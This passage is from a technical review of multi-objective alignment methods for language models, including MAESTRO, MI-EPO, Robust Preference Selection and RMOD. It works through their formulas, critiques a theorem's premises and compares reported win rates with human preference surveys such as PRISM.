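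One alternative is to change the range on a schedule. LambdaMix, the method in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, starts at equal weights and gradually introduces more extreme preferences. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a nine-billion-parameter model trained only at equal weights reached a hypervolume of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the full method. But its average helpfulness varied by only 0.12 across the eleven test preferences, compared with 1.93, so it offered almost no choice between outcomes. This comparison does not test whether the schedule is better than a fixed distribution.

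### MAESTRO: adjusting the distribution during training

Lee and colleagues adjust the distribution according to how well the model is doing. Their method, MAESTRO, produced the conditioned model that earlier comparisons have mentioned. Its objective is

maximise over θ the minimum over α of: average over w drawn from Dirichlet(α) of w·J(w).

Updates to the policy's parameters, θ, raise the average score, while updates to α lower it by making low-scoring preferences more common. The adversary, the part of the algorithm that updates α, keeps every concentration between 0.001 and 100.

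Training only on the worst preference would be simpler, but it would improve only that preference, and training would switch abruptly whenever another became the worst. Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution instead spreads training across preferences. With two objectives, however, the distribution can have one peak or favour both ends, but it cannot concentrate on two separate interior regions.

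Each iteration has these steps:

1. Draw eight requests, each with a preference from the current distribution, then generate and score a response to each.
2. Convert the scores into payoffs and use them to update α.
3. Draw 64 requests with preferences from the updated distribution, then generate and score the responses.
4. Update the policy on the ordinary weighted rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

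The payoffs in step 2 use approximate ranks, so that an objective with numerically larger scores does not dominate the update. On objective m, the rank score of response j is

r̃_jm = average over the other responses k of σ( τ·(r_jm − r_km) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A very large τ gives exact ranks, from 0 for the lowest response in the batch to 1 for the highest. Lee and colleagues use τ = 1, which also reflects how far apart the scores are. The payoff R_j is the weighted sum w_j·r̃_j. The concentrations then change by

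g_i = average over j of (R_j − b)·( ln w_ji − ψ(α_i) + ψ(α_1 + … + α_M) )

α_i ← α_i · exp(−η·g_i).

In these formulas, b is the average payoff in the batch, M is the number of objectives, η is a step size of 0.1, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If responses written for large weights on objective i have above-average payoffs, g_i is positive and α_i falls, so large weights on that objective become less common.

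### One update worked through

Suppose both concentrations are 1, so the second bracket simplifies to 1 + ln w_ji. Take a batch of two responses. The first, for weights (0.8, 0.2), scores (2, 1). The second, for weights (0.2, 0.8), scores (1, 0).

The first response leads by one point on each objective, so its rank scores are both σ(1) = 0.731, while those of the second are both 0.269. Since the weights sum to 1, the payoffs are also 0.731 and 0.269, which are 0.231 above and below their average. The updates are then

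g_1 = [ 0.231·(1 + ln 0.8) − 0.231·(1 + ln 0.2) ] / 2 = 0.160

g_2 = [ 0.231·(1 + ln 0.2) − 0.231·(1 + ln 0.8) ] / 2 = −0.160.

The concentrations change from (1, 1) to (0.984, 1.016), and the average weight on the first objective falls from 0.5 to 0.492, so training moves slightly towards users like the second one. One pass through the 30,000 BeaverTails requests takes about 470 such updates.

### What the theory guarantees

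Lee and colleagues prove that if some parameters θ* bring every user's weighted score within ε of the best that the same kind of model could reach for that user, then θ* also comes within ε of the best possible value of the minimax objective. This holds for any non-empty set of distributions the adversary can choose from. If ε is zero, the policy for every strictly positive preference vector is a supported point of the front.

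The converse is false, as they acknowledge, because parameters that solve the minimax problem can still leave some users with large shortfalls. The proposition therefore shows that the objective allows a good solution, but not that pursuing the objective leads to one.

### How MAESTRO performed

The experiments used Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. The most direct test of the adversary replaced it with fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on HH-RLHF. For harmlessness and helpfulness, 5 was the best fixed value, but MAESTRO covered the same range with a better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, 5 was the worst, and MAESTRO matched or beat all three. A developer who tuned the concentration on the first pair of objectives would therefore have picked the worst of the three for the second. However, the test tried only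 three values, and another, such as the 0.7 that MO-ODPO used for summaries, might have come closer to MAESTRO.

Lee and colleagues also compared MAESTRO with other methods, using five training runs per method. The table shows the preference gap and the lowest weighted score on the test preferences. The first four columns of results are for BeaverTails.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness: minimum | Gap | Humour and helpfulness: minimum | Gap | Summaries: minimum |
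|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 2.03 | 0.35 | 2.00 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.82 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 2.16 | −0.05 | 2.31 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.35 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.11 | −0.28 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO had the highest minimum and the smallest gap for both pairs. It also had the largest hypervolume (10.6 against 9.5 for Bone Soups on the first pair, and 8.9 against 7.0 on the second) and the highest inner product. It still led on the first pair under the re-scoring with other reward models described earlier.

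On summaries, its minimum score ranked only fourth of the five. The two summary objectives barely conflict, so a user's score depends mostly on the general level of each reward model's scores. The lowest score therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of zero more than poor service to that user, and the rank payoffs ignore such differences in level.

The tables do not include models trained separately for each preference, so they cannot be used to estimate shortfalls. The plotted fronts do include these models, and MAESTRO matched or exceeded them there after 8.95 GPU hours of training, compared with 101.94 for the separate models. MAESTRO needs fewer hours because it trains one model in a single pass through the data. Its adversary adds a little computation, since it needs eight extra responses for every 64 used to train the policy.

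The trained model could also follow preferences over pairs of objectives it had not been trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the objectives named in its prompt, to humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. In both cases, the scores covered four to five times the range of the untrained base model's. This suggests that the model had learned to act on stated weights in general, rather than just memorising answers for particular weights.

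### Low scores are not the same as large shortfalls

The minimax objective is flawed because its adversary selects preferences with low scores, while the preferences that need more training are those furthest below their best attainable scores. On the quarter-circle front, with weights that sum to 1, the best attainable score is 1 for a user who cares about one objective and only 0.71 for a user with equal weights. The adversary would therefore shift training towards equal weights even if the model served every user perfectly.

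This also applies to fronts other than the quarter circle. The best attainable score is a convex function of the weights, so at equal weights it can never exceed the average of the best scores when all the weight is on one objective or the other. Scaling each preference vector to length 1 would make the best score the same for every preference on the quarter circle, but not on other fronts.

The flaw also affects which models count as solutions. Suppose a model ignores its users' preferences and always produces the outcome (0.71, 0.71), so that every user's weighted score is 0.71. A perfect model's lowest score is also 0.71, so the two models are equally good when judged by the worst single preference. Yet under the first model, users who care about only one objective score 29 per cent less than they could. Restricting the adversary to Dirichlet distributions with concentrations up to 100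 barely separates the two models, with values of 0.709 for the perfect model and 0.707 for the other.

The rank payoffs do not solve the problem. For three perfectly served users on the quarter circle with weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), the payoff at τ = 1 is 0.54 for the middle user and 0.61 for the other two. Starting from (1, 1), both concentrations rise by about 0.08 per cent, which favours the middle although nobody has a shortfall. Exact ranks widen the gap, to 0.5 against 0.9, because a balanced response ranks in the middle on both objectives while each of the others ranks first on the objective its user cares about most.

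Lee and colleagues show that when scores within a batch are close together, the payoff is approximately a constant plus a multiple of w·(r − r̄), where r̄ is the batch's average reward vector. Subtracting r̄ corrects for some objectives having higher scores than others. Measuring the shortfall would instead require subtracting the best attainable score for w. Lee and colleagues describe the payoff as a heuristic and do not claim it follows the exact gradient of the minimax objective.

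They also report that weighted scores were much higher at the two ends than near the centre, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on trade-offs where the objectives conflict. A perfect model could produce the same pattern, so it is not evidence that the centre needed more training. However, the results for humour and helpfulness suggest that the flaw did little harm there. A fixed concentration of 5, which puts most draws near the centre, was the worst choice for that pair, and MAESTRO did not have the same problem. A plot of the concentrations over a training run would show whether the adversary stayed away from the centre or moved there too slowly to matter.

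### Replacing the score with the shortfall

Researchers who generate training environments automatically also face this problem. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) considers an algorithm that designs mazes for an agent. If the algorithm is rewarded when the agent scores badly, it has an incentive to build mazes with no route to the goal, which teach the agent nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues instead train a second agent and reward the algorithm for regret, estimated as the second agent's score minus the first's. Both agents fail in an impossible maze, so the regret is zero.

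A policy's regret on a preference is how far it falls short of the best policy for that preference. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that computing regret exactly requires the best policy for every task, which is generally unavailable.

A rough estimate might be enough to choose preferences. Because the best attainable score is convex, a straight line between its values at two weight vectors is never below it. A developer could train separate models for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), join their scores with straight lines, and measure how far the conditioned model falls below those lines. On the quarter circle, this would overstate a perfect model's shortfall by at most 0.06, whereas its raw scores vary by 0.29. The model at equal weights is needed because a line between the two ends alone would be flat. Based on the training time Lee and colleagues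 measured, the three runs would take about 28 GPU hours, roughly three times as long as training MAESTRO. Any failure of those runs to reach their optima would also distort the estimate.

### Making the answers depend on the preference

Training on a preference more often may not help if the model writes similar answers for every preference. Xie, Ban and colleagues found this problem in MO-ODPO in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). Responses to the same preference varied widely in their rewards, and the rewards for different preferences overlapped heavily. Training on such responses teaches the model little about how preferences differ.

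Their method, MI-EPO, aims to increase the mutual information between the response and the preference, which measures how much a response reveals about the preference it was written for. For each request, the algorithm draws two preference vectors, w⁺ and w⁻, and generates two responses for w⁺. It trains on comparisons between these responses, as MO-ODPO does, and adds a second loss for each response y:

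−log σ( β_w·[ ℓ(y, w⁺) − ℓ(y, w⁻) ] ), where ℓ(y, w) = log( π(y | x, w) / π_ref(y | x, w) ).

The update holds the w⁺ term fixed, so it works by making y less likely when the prompt contains w⁻. The table compares the two methods. Its last column gives the determinant of the rewards' covariance matrix under a single preference, which measures how much the rewards vary. Lower values mean more consistent answers.

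| Task | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two objectives | MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Safety, two objectives | MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| Assistant, two objectives | MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistant, two objectives | MI-EPO | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Assistant, three objectives | MO-ODPO | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Assistant, three objectives | MI-EPO | 5.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

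MI-EPO did better on every measure, though only modestly on the assistant task with two objectives. The second loss may not account for all the improvement, because MO-ODPO chooses one preferred response by its weighted sum, while MI-EPO makes a separate comparison for each objective and weights the resulting losses. For a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), MO-ODPO might train entirely towards the first response, while MI-EPO trains partly towards each.

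Lee and colleagues blamed MO-ODPO's failure in their experiments on a smaller base model and low-rank adapters. Xie, Ban and colleagues also used a seven-billion-parameter model with low-rank adapters on the safety task, and MO-ODPO was the best of the existing methods they tested, so size and adapters cannot be the whole explanation. One difference that may matter is that Xie, Ban and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on prompts that included weights.

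The second loss separates the answers for two preferences even when the same answer is best for both. Of the four summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*, the one-paragraph summary B is best for weights (0.5, 0.5) and also for (0.4, 0.6). If the algorithm draws the first as w⁺ and the second as w⁻, it makes B less likely for the second user. The effect is probably small, since β_w is only 0.01, a tenth of the corresponding value in the main loss. MI-EPO also leaves developers to choose the distribution. Xie, Ban and colleagues used a fixed concentration of 0.5 for the safety task and 1.0 for the assistant.

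## Selecting among answers written for nearby preferences

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and use more computation on each request. The system generates several answers, scores each with the user's preference weights and returns the one with the highest score. Mao and colleagues propose closing the coverage gap this way, but their system generates answers for preferences near the user's rather than for the user's exact preferences.

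### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from one model and keeps the one with the highest score. Among the four summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*, the one-paragraph summary B has the best score under equal weights, and the reference model writes it 20 per cent of the time. Five draws include B with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, so choosing the best of five raises the average weighted score from 5.6 to 6.2 without any training. The same five draws can serve other users, because only the scoring depends on the weights. But the two-sentence summary A is best for a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), and the reference model writes it only 10 per cent of the time, so five draws include it in only 41 per cent of cases.

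Selection cannot move far from the model it samples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known bound on the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound is 0.81 for five answers and only 3.6 for a hundred. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of writing the answer a user wants, five answers will include it about 5 per cent of the time.

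More draws also give the system more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this eventually happens as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies win rates, the measure that Mao and colleagues use. It proves that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if n is well tuned and the reward model usually ranks pairs of the model's own answers correctly. Best-of-n at the user's own preference is therefore a strong baseline.

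### How Robust Preference Selection works

The method of Mao and colleagues, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), has three steps for a user with target direction v:

1. Sample five directions within 30 degrees of v.
2. Write one answer for each direction, with that direction's weights in the system prompt.
3. Score all five answers by v·r and return the highest scorer.

The baseline writes five answers for v itself and selects among them in the same way. Both methods take the same amount of compute. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, each answer took 16.8 seconds, so either method takes about 84 seconds per request if it writes the answers one after another.

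Suppose a user weights helpfulness and verbosity equally, so the target is 45 degrees. The table shows five invented examples of RPS answers, each scored from 0 to 100 on both qualities.

| Direction the answer was written for | Helpfulness and verbosity | Score under its own direction | Score under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | (70, 46) | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| 30° | (70, 55) | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| 40° | (64, 57) | 85.7 | 85.6 |
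| 60° | (54, 60) | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| 70° | (42, 66) | 76.4 | 76.4 |

Suppose the baseline's five answers score 81.3, 82.7, 83.4, 84.9 and 86.3 under the target. RPS returns the answer written for 30 degrees, which scores 88.4 and beats the baseline's best. RPS's candidates have a lower average than the baseline's, 82.6 compared with 83.7, but RPS still wins because their scores are more spread out. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to the neighbours' answers being better to begin with.

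### The theorem and its premises

The theorem states that the best of k answers written for neighbouring directions has a higher expected score under the target than the best of k answers written for the target. The formal version has two premises:

- Dominance: for every neighbour v_i, an answer written for v_i and scored under v_i is at least as likely to reach any given score as an answer written for the target and scored under the target. For some scores it is more likely.
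- Local consistency: scoring an answer under the target instead of v_i changes its score by at most L·α_i, where α_i is the angle between the two directions and L is a constant.

The last step of the proof is sound. The best of k independent answers falls below a score t only if all k do, and the probability of that is the product of their separate probabilities. So if each neighbour's answer is less likely to fall below t than an answer written for the target, the best of them is also less likely to. The problem is in the earlier steps of the proof.

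In the main text, Mao and colleagues assume only that the neighbours' average score is higher, which does not guarantee that their best answer scores higher. If a neighbour's answers always score 60, while the target's answers score 30 or 70 equally often, the neighbour has the higher average, but the best of five answers for the target scores 70 in 97 per cent of cases. The formal version avoids this problem by assuming dominance.

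Dominance must also hold for every neighbour. The argument for this premise is that models do better on directions closer to the centre of their training. But a 30-degree neighbourhood extends to both sides of the target, so it includes directions farther from the centre, where the same argument implies that models do worse than on the target.

This difficulty remains with more objectives. Mao and colleagues show that the number of neighbours need not grow rapidly as objectives are added. For d objectives, they construct a neighbourhood of only 2(d − 1) directions, in pairs that tilt away from the target in opposite ways. But if the target is within 90 degrees of the training centre, at least one direction in each pair is farther from that centre than the target is.

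### The missing margin

Local consistency is true whenever rewards are bounded. If no reward vector is longer than R, then

|v·r − v_i·r| ≤ 2R·sin(α_i/2).

The right-hand side is 0.09R at 5 degrees, 0.17R at 10 and 0.52R at 30. An answer that scores S_i under its own direction is therefore only guaranteed to score at least S_i − L·α_i under the target. The proof works only if the neighbour's advantage in the first premise is larger than this error, but the theorem does not require that.

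The theorem is false without the margin. Suppose the target is 45 degrees and the model always writes an answer scoring (50, 50) for it, which has a value of 70.7 under the target's direction. For a neighbour at 15 degrees, the model always writes an answer scoring (75, 10), which has a value of 75.0 under the neighbour's direction. Both premises hold, but the neighbour's answer has a value of only 60.1 under the target's direction, so a user at the target who receives it is worse off.

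The actual error is often well below 0.52R. An answer scoring (60, 50) is worth 70.9 at 15 degrees and 77.8 at 45, a difference of 6.9 points, while the bound is 40. This example also shows another weakness of the dominance premise, since the same answer gains seven points just from being scored under a different direction. Comparing scores under two directions therefore mixes differences in quality with differences in scale. It would be better to compare the two sets of answers under the target alone, which would require no new answers because RPS and the baseline already compute those scores.

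Mao and colleagues checked local consistency on HelpSteer2 by rotating directions and correlating the scores before and after. Their appendix reports correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 at 5 degrees and 0.93 to 0.96 at 10, although the main text gives 0.98 to 0.99 for both. They did not test 30 degrees. If the neighbours are spread evenly, two-thirds of them are more than 10 degrees from the target. The gap between the reported correlations and 1 grows roughly with the square of the angle. If that pattern continued, the correlation at 30 degrees would be roughly between 0.4 and 0.7. Even a perfect correlation would not establish the margin, because subtracting 15 points from every score leaves the correlation at 1.

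Mao and colleagues call the premises "mild conditions" in their ICLR 2026 abstract. Local consistency is mild, but assuming dominance with a sufficient margin is close to assuming the conclusion, so whether RPS helps is an empirical question.

### Results with two automatic judges

The experiments covered three models with seven billion parameters each: the directional model that Wang and colleagues trained with DPA; Zephyr-7B-Beta, trained with DPO; and Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The requests came from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518). The eight target directions ranged from 10 to 45 degrees in steps of 5.

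The table gives the percentage of comparisons that RPS won against the baseline, averaged over the eight directions. The first figure in each cell is from GPT-4o-mini and the second from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 58.7 / 53.3 | 58.8 / 57.7 | 59.7 / 54.3 |
| DPO | 52.1 / 51.0 | 52.4 / 51.8 | 53.4 / 56.2 |
| SFT | 52.0 / 51.3 | 56.0 / 52.1 | 65.4 / 58.7 |

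Every average is above 50 per cent, though many only slightly. The average for the SFT model on HelpSteer2 is uncertain even under one judge, because the summary table gives 65.4 per cent, the text gives 67.3, and the results for the eight separate directions average 68.0.

Mao and colleagues emphasise that the gain grows with the angle, but the judges differ on its size. For the DPA model on UltraFeedback at 45 degrees, the neighbours' answers have a win rate of 69.1 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 57.6 per cent with Claude. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both methods, and the judge always picks the higher score, the neighbours' answers are better on average by roughly half a standard deviation according to GPT-4o-mini and by less than a fifth of one according to Claude.

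On HelpSteer, the trend depends on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the DPA model's win rate rises steadily from 56 to 64 per cent. With Claude as judge, it stays between 58 and 59 per cent from 15 to 35 degrees, then drops to about 52 per cent at 40 and 45 degrees.

The largest gain, and the hardest to explain, was for the SFT model on HelpSteer2 at 45 degrees, where RPS won 94.3 per cent of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini and 83.5 per cent according to Claude. On UltraFeedback, the figures for the same model and direction were 52.4 and 50.6 per cent. By the same conversion, 94.3 per cent would require the neighbours' answers to be one and a half standard deviations better. Changing two numbers in the prompt is unlikely to improve answers that much, and on only one dataset, when the model never learned to use those numbers.

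Tests of other settings suggest that the main run was unusual. With five neighbours within 30 degrees, the SFT model's average win rate on HelpSteer2 was 67.3 per cent. With three or four neighbours, or with a radius of 20 or 40 degrees, it was between 55.7 and 56.4 per cent. Going from five candidates to four should make little difference, since the expected best score falls only from 1.16 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and it falls for the baseline too. For the DPO model, the same four variants had win rates between 48.5 and 50.1 per cent, so the gain disappeared. Repeating the main setting with fresh samples would show how much of its advantage is luck.

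### Human judgements

Mao and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare answers to HelpSteer2 requests. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows the percentage of comparisons RPS won.

| Model | Target at 20° | Target at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| DPO | 52.9 | 50.4 |
| SFT | 55.6 | 85.5 |

The workers agreed with the automatic judges about the two large gains at 45 degrees. Their other results give less evidence of gains. Even if the study used all 518 requests, each figure would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so 50.6% and 50.4% are indistinguishable from no effect. The workers earned one cent per comparison, which does not encourage careful reading of two long answers.

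The instructions also defined verbosity differently, as how appropriate the length is, neither too short nor unnecessarily long, whereas a user at 45 degrees in the original setting wants more words for their own sake. The workers were judging something closer to overall quality, so their votes are better evidence that RPS found good answers than that it found answers matching an unusual preference.

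The selection step may have had a similar problem. Mao and colleagues describe using the reward model's first output as the helpfulness score and its sixth as the verbosity score. Wang and colleagues, who trained that model, report that its first five outputs are HelpSteer's attributes, which include verbosity, and that the other five are UltraFeedback's, which do not. If the code follows Mao and colleagues' description, both methods selected for helpfulness and a second measure of quality, and verbosity had no direct effect on which answer the user received.

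### Extrapolating from the trained range

Of the three models, only the DPA model has trained directions, so it provides the only direct test of the coverage explanation. Its training directions ran from −45 to 0 degrees. All eight test directions reward longer answers and lie 10 to 45 degrees beyond that range, so the experiment tests extrapolation.

The table shows how many of a target's neighbours could lie inside that range, assuming RPS samples evenly within 30 degrees. The win rates are percentages for the DPA model on UltraFeedback.

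| Target | Neighbourhood | Share in the trained range | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | −20° to 40° | 33% | 55.1 | 53.4 |
| 20° | −10° to 50° | 17% | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| 30° | 0° to 60° | 0% | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| 40° | 10° to 70° | 0% | 64.9 | 55.0 |
| 45° | 15° to 75° | 0% | 69.1 | 57.6 |

Both judges report the largest gain from RPS at 45 degrees, where even the nearest possible neighbour is 15 degrees outside the range. If RPS worked by borrowing answers from well-trained directions, it should help most where such directions are within reach. Even the shares in the first two rows may be too high, because Mao and colleagues describe the weights in the prompt as whole numbers from 0 to 100, which would rule out every direction with a negative weight on verbosity.

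The explanation could still hold in a weaker form if performance declines gradually outside the trained range, so that a neighbour at 15 degrees gets better answers than the target at 45. But half the neighbourhood lies between 45 and 75 degrees, where performance should be even worse.

Those farther neighbours might also help because a model that never trained on requests for more words may respond to them too weakly. Asking for 70 degrees could then produce the length that a user at 45 degrees wanted. One published example from the DPO model is consistent with this. Asked for synonyms of "beautiful", the model listed ten under the baseline and fifty under RPS, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the list of fifty.

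### Variety as a rival explanation

The DPO and SFT models have no trained directions, so coverage cannot explain their gains. Mao and colleagues suggest that RPS guides models that lack explicit preference training.

A simpler possibility is that five different prompts produce more varied answers than five draws from the same prompt, as in the worked example. Suppose the neighbours' answers have the same average score as the target's, but a standard deviation 10 per cent larger. If scores are normally distributed and the judge always picks the higher one, RPS would win 54 to 55 per cent of comparisons. Most of the gains for the DPO and SFT models are no bigger than that.

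Variety improves best-of-n even when no preferences are involved. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. With the same prompt every time, the model solved 82.1 per cent of the problems. Adding a different problem-solving instruction to each prompt made the solutions less alike and raised this to 89.9 per cent. Adding lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" instead did not make the solutions less alike, and the model solved 81.6 per cent.

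The added text therefore has to be meaningful. In a test on mathematics and programming, ideas relevant to the problem helped most, while unrelated ideas and verbatim repetition of the question did not help. Making the model's word choices more random did not match the benefit of varied instructions. On another programming benchmark, Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a range of randomness settings, and the best result with varied instructions was still 2.6 per cent above the best without them.

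Stating slightly different weights might be another meaningful change to the prompt. The size of these gains does not carry over to RPS, though, because programming exercises have correct answers that tests can verify, while RPS uses an imperfect reward model to choose among only five candidates.

Varied answers help only with the right selection rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues found no consistent gain when the system returned the most common answer instead of the best one. Despite the phrase "neighborhood consensus" in the paper's title, RPS uses the better rule and returns the highest-scoring answer, even if the other four contradict it.

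Three controls would separate the explanations:

- Write five answers from five paraphrases of the prompt, all stating the target's weights. If this does as well as RPS, the neighbouring directions add nothing beyond variety.
- For the DPA model, use only the neighbours nearer the trained range, then only those farther away. Coverage predicts that the nearer ones win and the farther ones lose. If the model responds too weakly to requests for length, the farther ones should win.
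- Test targets well inside the trained range, such as −20 degrees. Coverage predicts no gain there, while variety predicts about the same gain as elsewhere.

The results indicate that varying the stated preference sometimes improves best-of-five selection with no extra compute. Until someone runs such controls, they do not establish that the improvement comes from filling a coverage gap.

### Selecting without knowing the user's weights

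RPS needs a target direction in order to choose its neighbours and score their answers. RMOD, the decoding method from *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, selects without one. It builds an answer in blocks:

1. The model writes 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each.
2. For each objective, a separately trained value function predicts the score that the finished answer would get after each continuation.
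3. An optimiser finds the least favourable weights, meaning those that minimise an exponential average of the continuations' weighted values.
4. The system keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value under those weights, and repeats the process.

If each block is a whole answer, RMOD becomes best-of-n selection with weights chosen by an adversary. Its last step still uses a weighted sum, so it cannot pick an answer that loses under every set of weights, such as the guarded answer about cleaning products.

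In the experiments, GPT-4o scored answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, and an answer won if its lower score beat the lower score of the original model's answer. RMOD's answers won 59.1 per cent of the time, and the same block-by-block selection with equal weights won 57.6 per cent. If this comparison used the study's standard 1,024 test requests, the difference is about the size of the standard error. When the training reward models scored the answers instead, RMOD's advantage over other decoding methods was larger, up to 20 per cent.

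Finding the weights adds less than 4.5 per cent to the time per token, but working in blocks is slow. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for choosing among 16 whole answers and 0.32 for writing one. Fine-tuning the model on RMOD's answers kept most of the benefit at the speed of a single answer, with a win rate of 57.9 per cent. On a dataset with up to ten objectives, RMOD's worst score was consistently better than that of equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

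## Wishes that a set of weights does not express

Most of the methods so far start from a preference vector that the user supplies. Training on more preferences helps that user only if the vector describes what they want, and it may not, for any of four reasons:

- the user cares about a quality that none of the objectives measures;
- the user wants a limit or an order of priority instead of a trade-off;
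- the right balance changes from one request to the next;
- the user knows what they want but cannot put it in numbers.

The case for covering the preference space also assumes that users' wishes are spread across it.

### How far people's wishes spread

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. The participants first used a slider to rate how important various qualities are in a language model, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

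On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average, with standard deviations of about 15. They disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings are not weights, because someone who rates every quality at 88 has not said which to give up when two conflict.

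Choosing between answers does force a trade-off. In the US sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others picked at random. If all the models were equally popular, the figure would be 25 per cent. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy a whole population. But one person's ratings also vary with the topic and from moment to moment, so the other 55 per cent does not directly measure how much people differ.

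*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares people's wishes with models' answers. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60 and picked one of four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. The researchers used these choices to place participants on two World Values Survey scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy).

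Participants clustered near the middle of both scales, but every country had many people in each of the four quadrants. The English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely in one quadrant, secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41 per cent of participants scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

Some of the human spread is noise. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests concerned these two scales, or about seven per scale if the requests were evenly split. If people picked at random among the three written answers, their scores, which run from 0 to 1, would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The 41 per cent also applies only to what models write by default, not to what they could write if a user asked for something else.

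### Qualities that no objective measures

Suppose a parent wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that a ten-year-old can read, and the model's objectives are helpfulness and brevity. If a plain summary and an academic one both score 6 for helpfulness and 7 for brevity, they tie under every preference vector, so the parent can't use the weights to request the plain one. Training on more weights doesn't break the tie, so the developer has to add an objective.

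Lists of objectives probably leave out qualities that matter to many people. In the PRISM survey, 332 of the 1,500 participants used a free-text box to enter something other than the listed qualities.

Adding an objective requires comparisons between answers that differ on it. If all the candidate answers are equally secular, people's choices between them don't show how much they value a religious answer. Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent. Asking the model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

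They then tested whether models could learn each value from such data. A judge model compared answers to the opening messages from PRISM and chose the one closer to a given value. The team fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices. With independently written answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers, which all came from one model, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't measure how satisfied people would be with the fine-tuned models.

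### Limits and priorities

A user who says "never exceed 100 words" does not want a longer answer, however helpful it is, but a weighted sum trades length against helpfulness at a fixed rate. The table gives invented helpfulness scores for answers of three lengths.

| Length of answer | Simple request | Complex request |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 4 | 1 |
| 100 words | 6 | 6 |
| 150 words | 7 | 9 |

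With a penalty of 1.5 points per 50 words, the answer with the highest weighted sum is 100 words long for the simple request but 150 words for the complex one, which breaks the limit. With a penalty of 4 points, it is 100 words for the complex request but only 50 for the simple one, which needlessly loses two points of helpfulness. The simple request needs a penalty between 1 and 2 points, and the complex one needs a penalty between 3 and 5. No fixed weights give the best permitted answer to both, so adding more trained preferences does not help.

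Checking the finished answers does help, because a system can write several, discard any over 100 words and return the most helpful of the rest. The thresholds in MOPO, the constrained training method described earlier, would not guarantee that every answer stays within 100 words, because they apply to averages and would allow a 150-word answer for every 50-word one.

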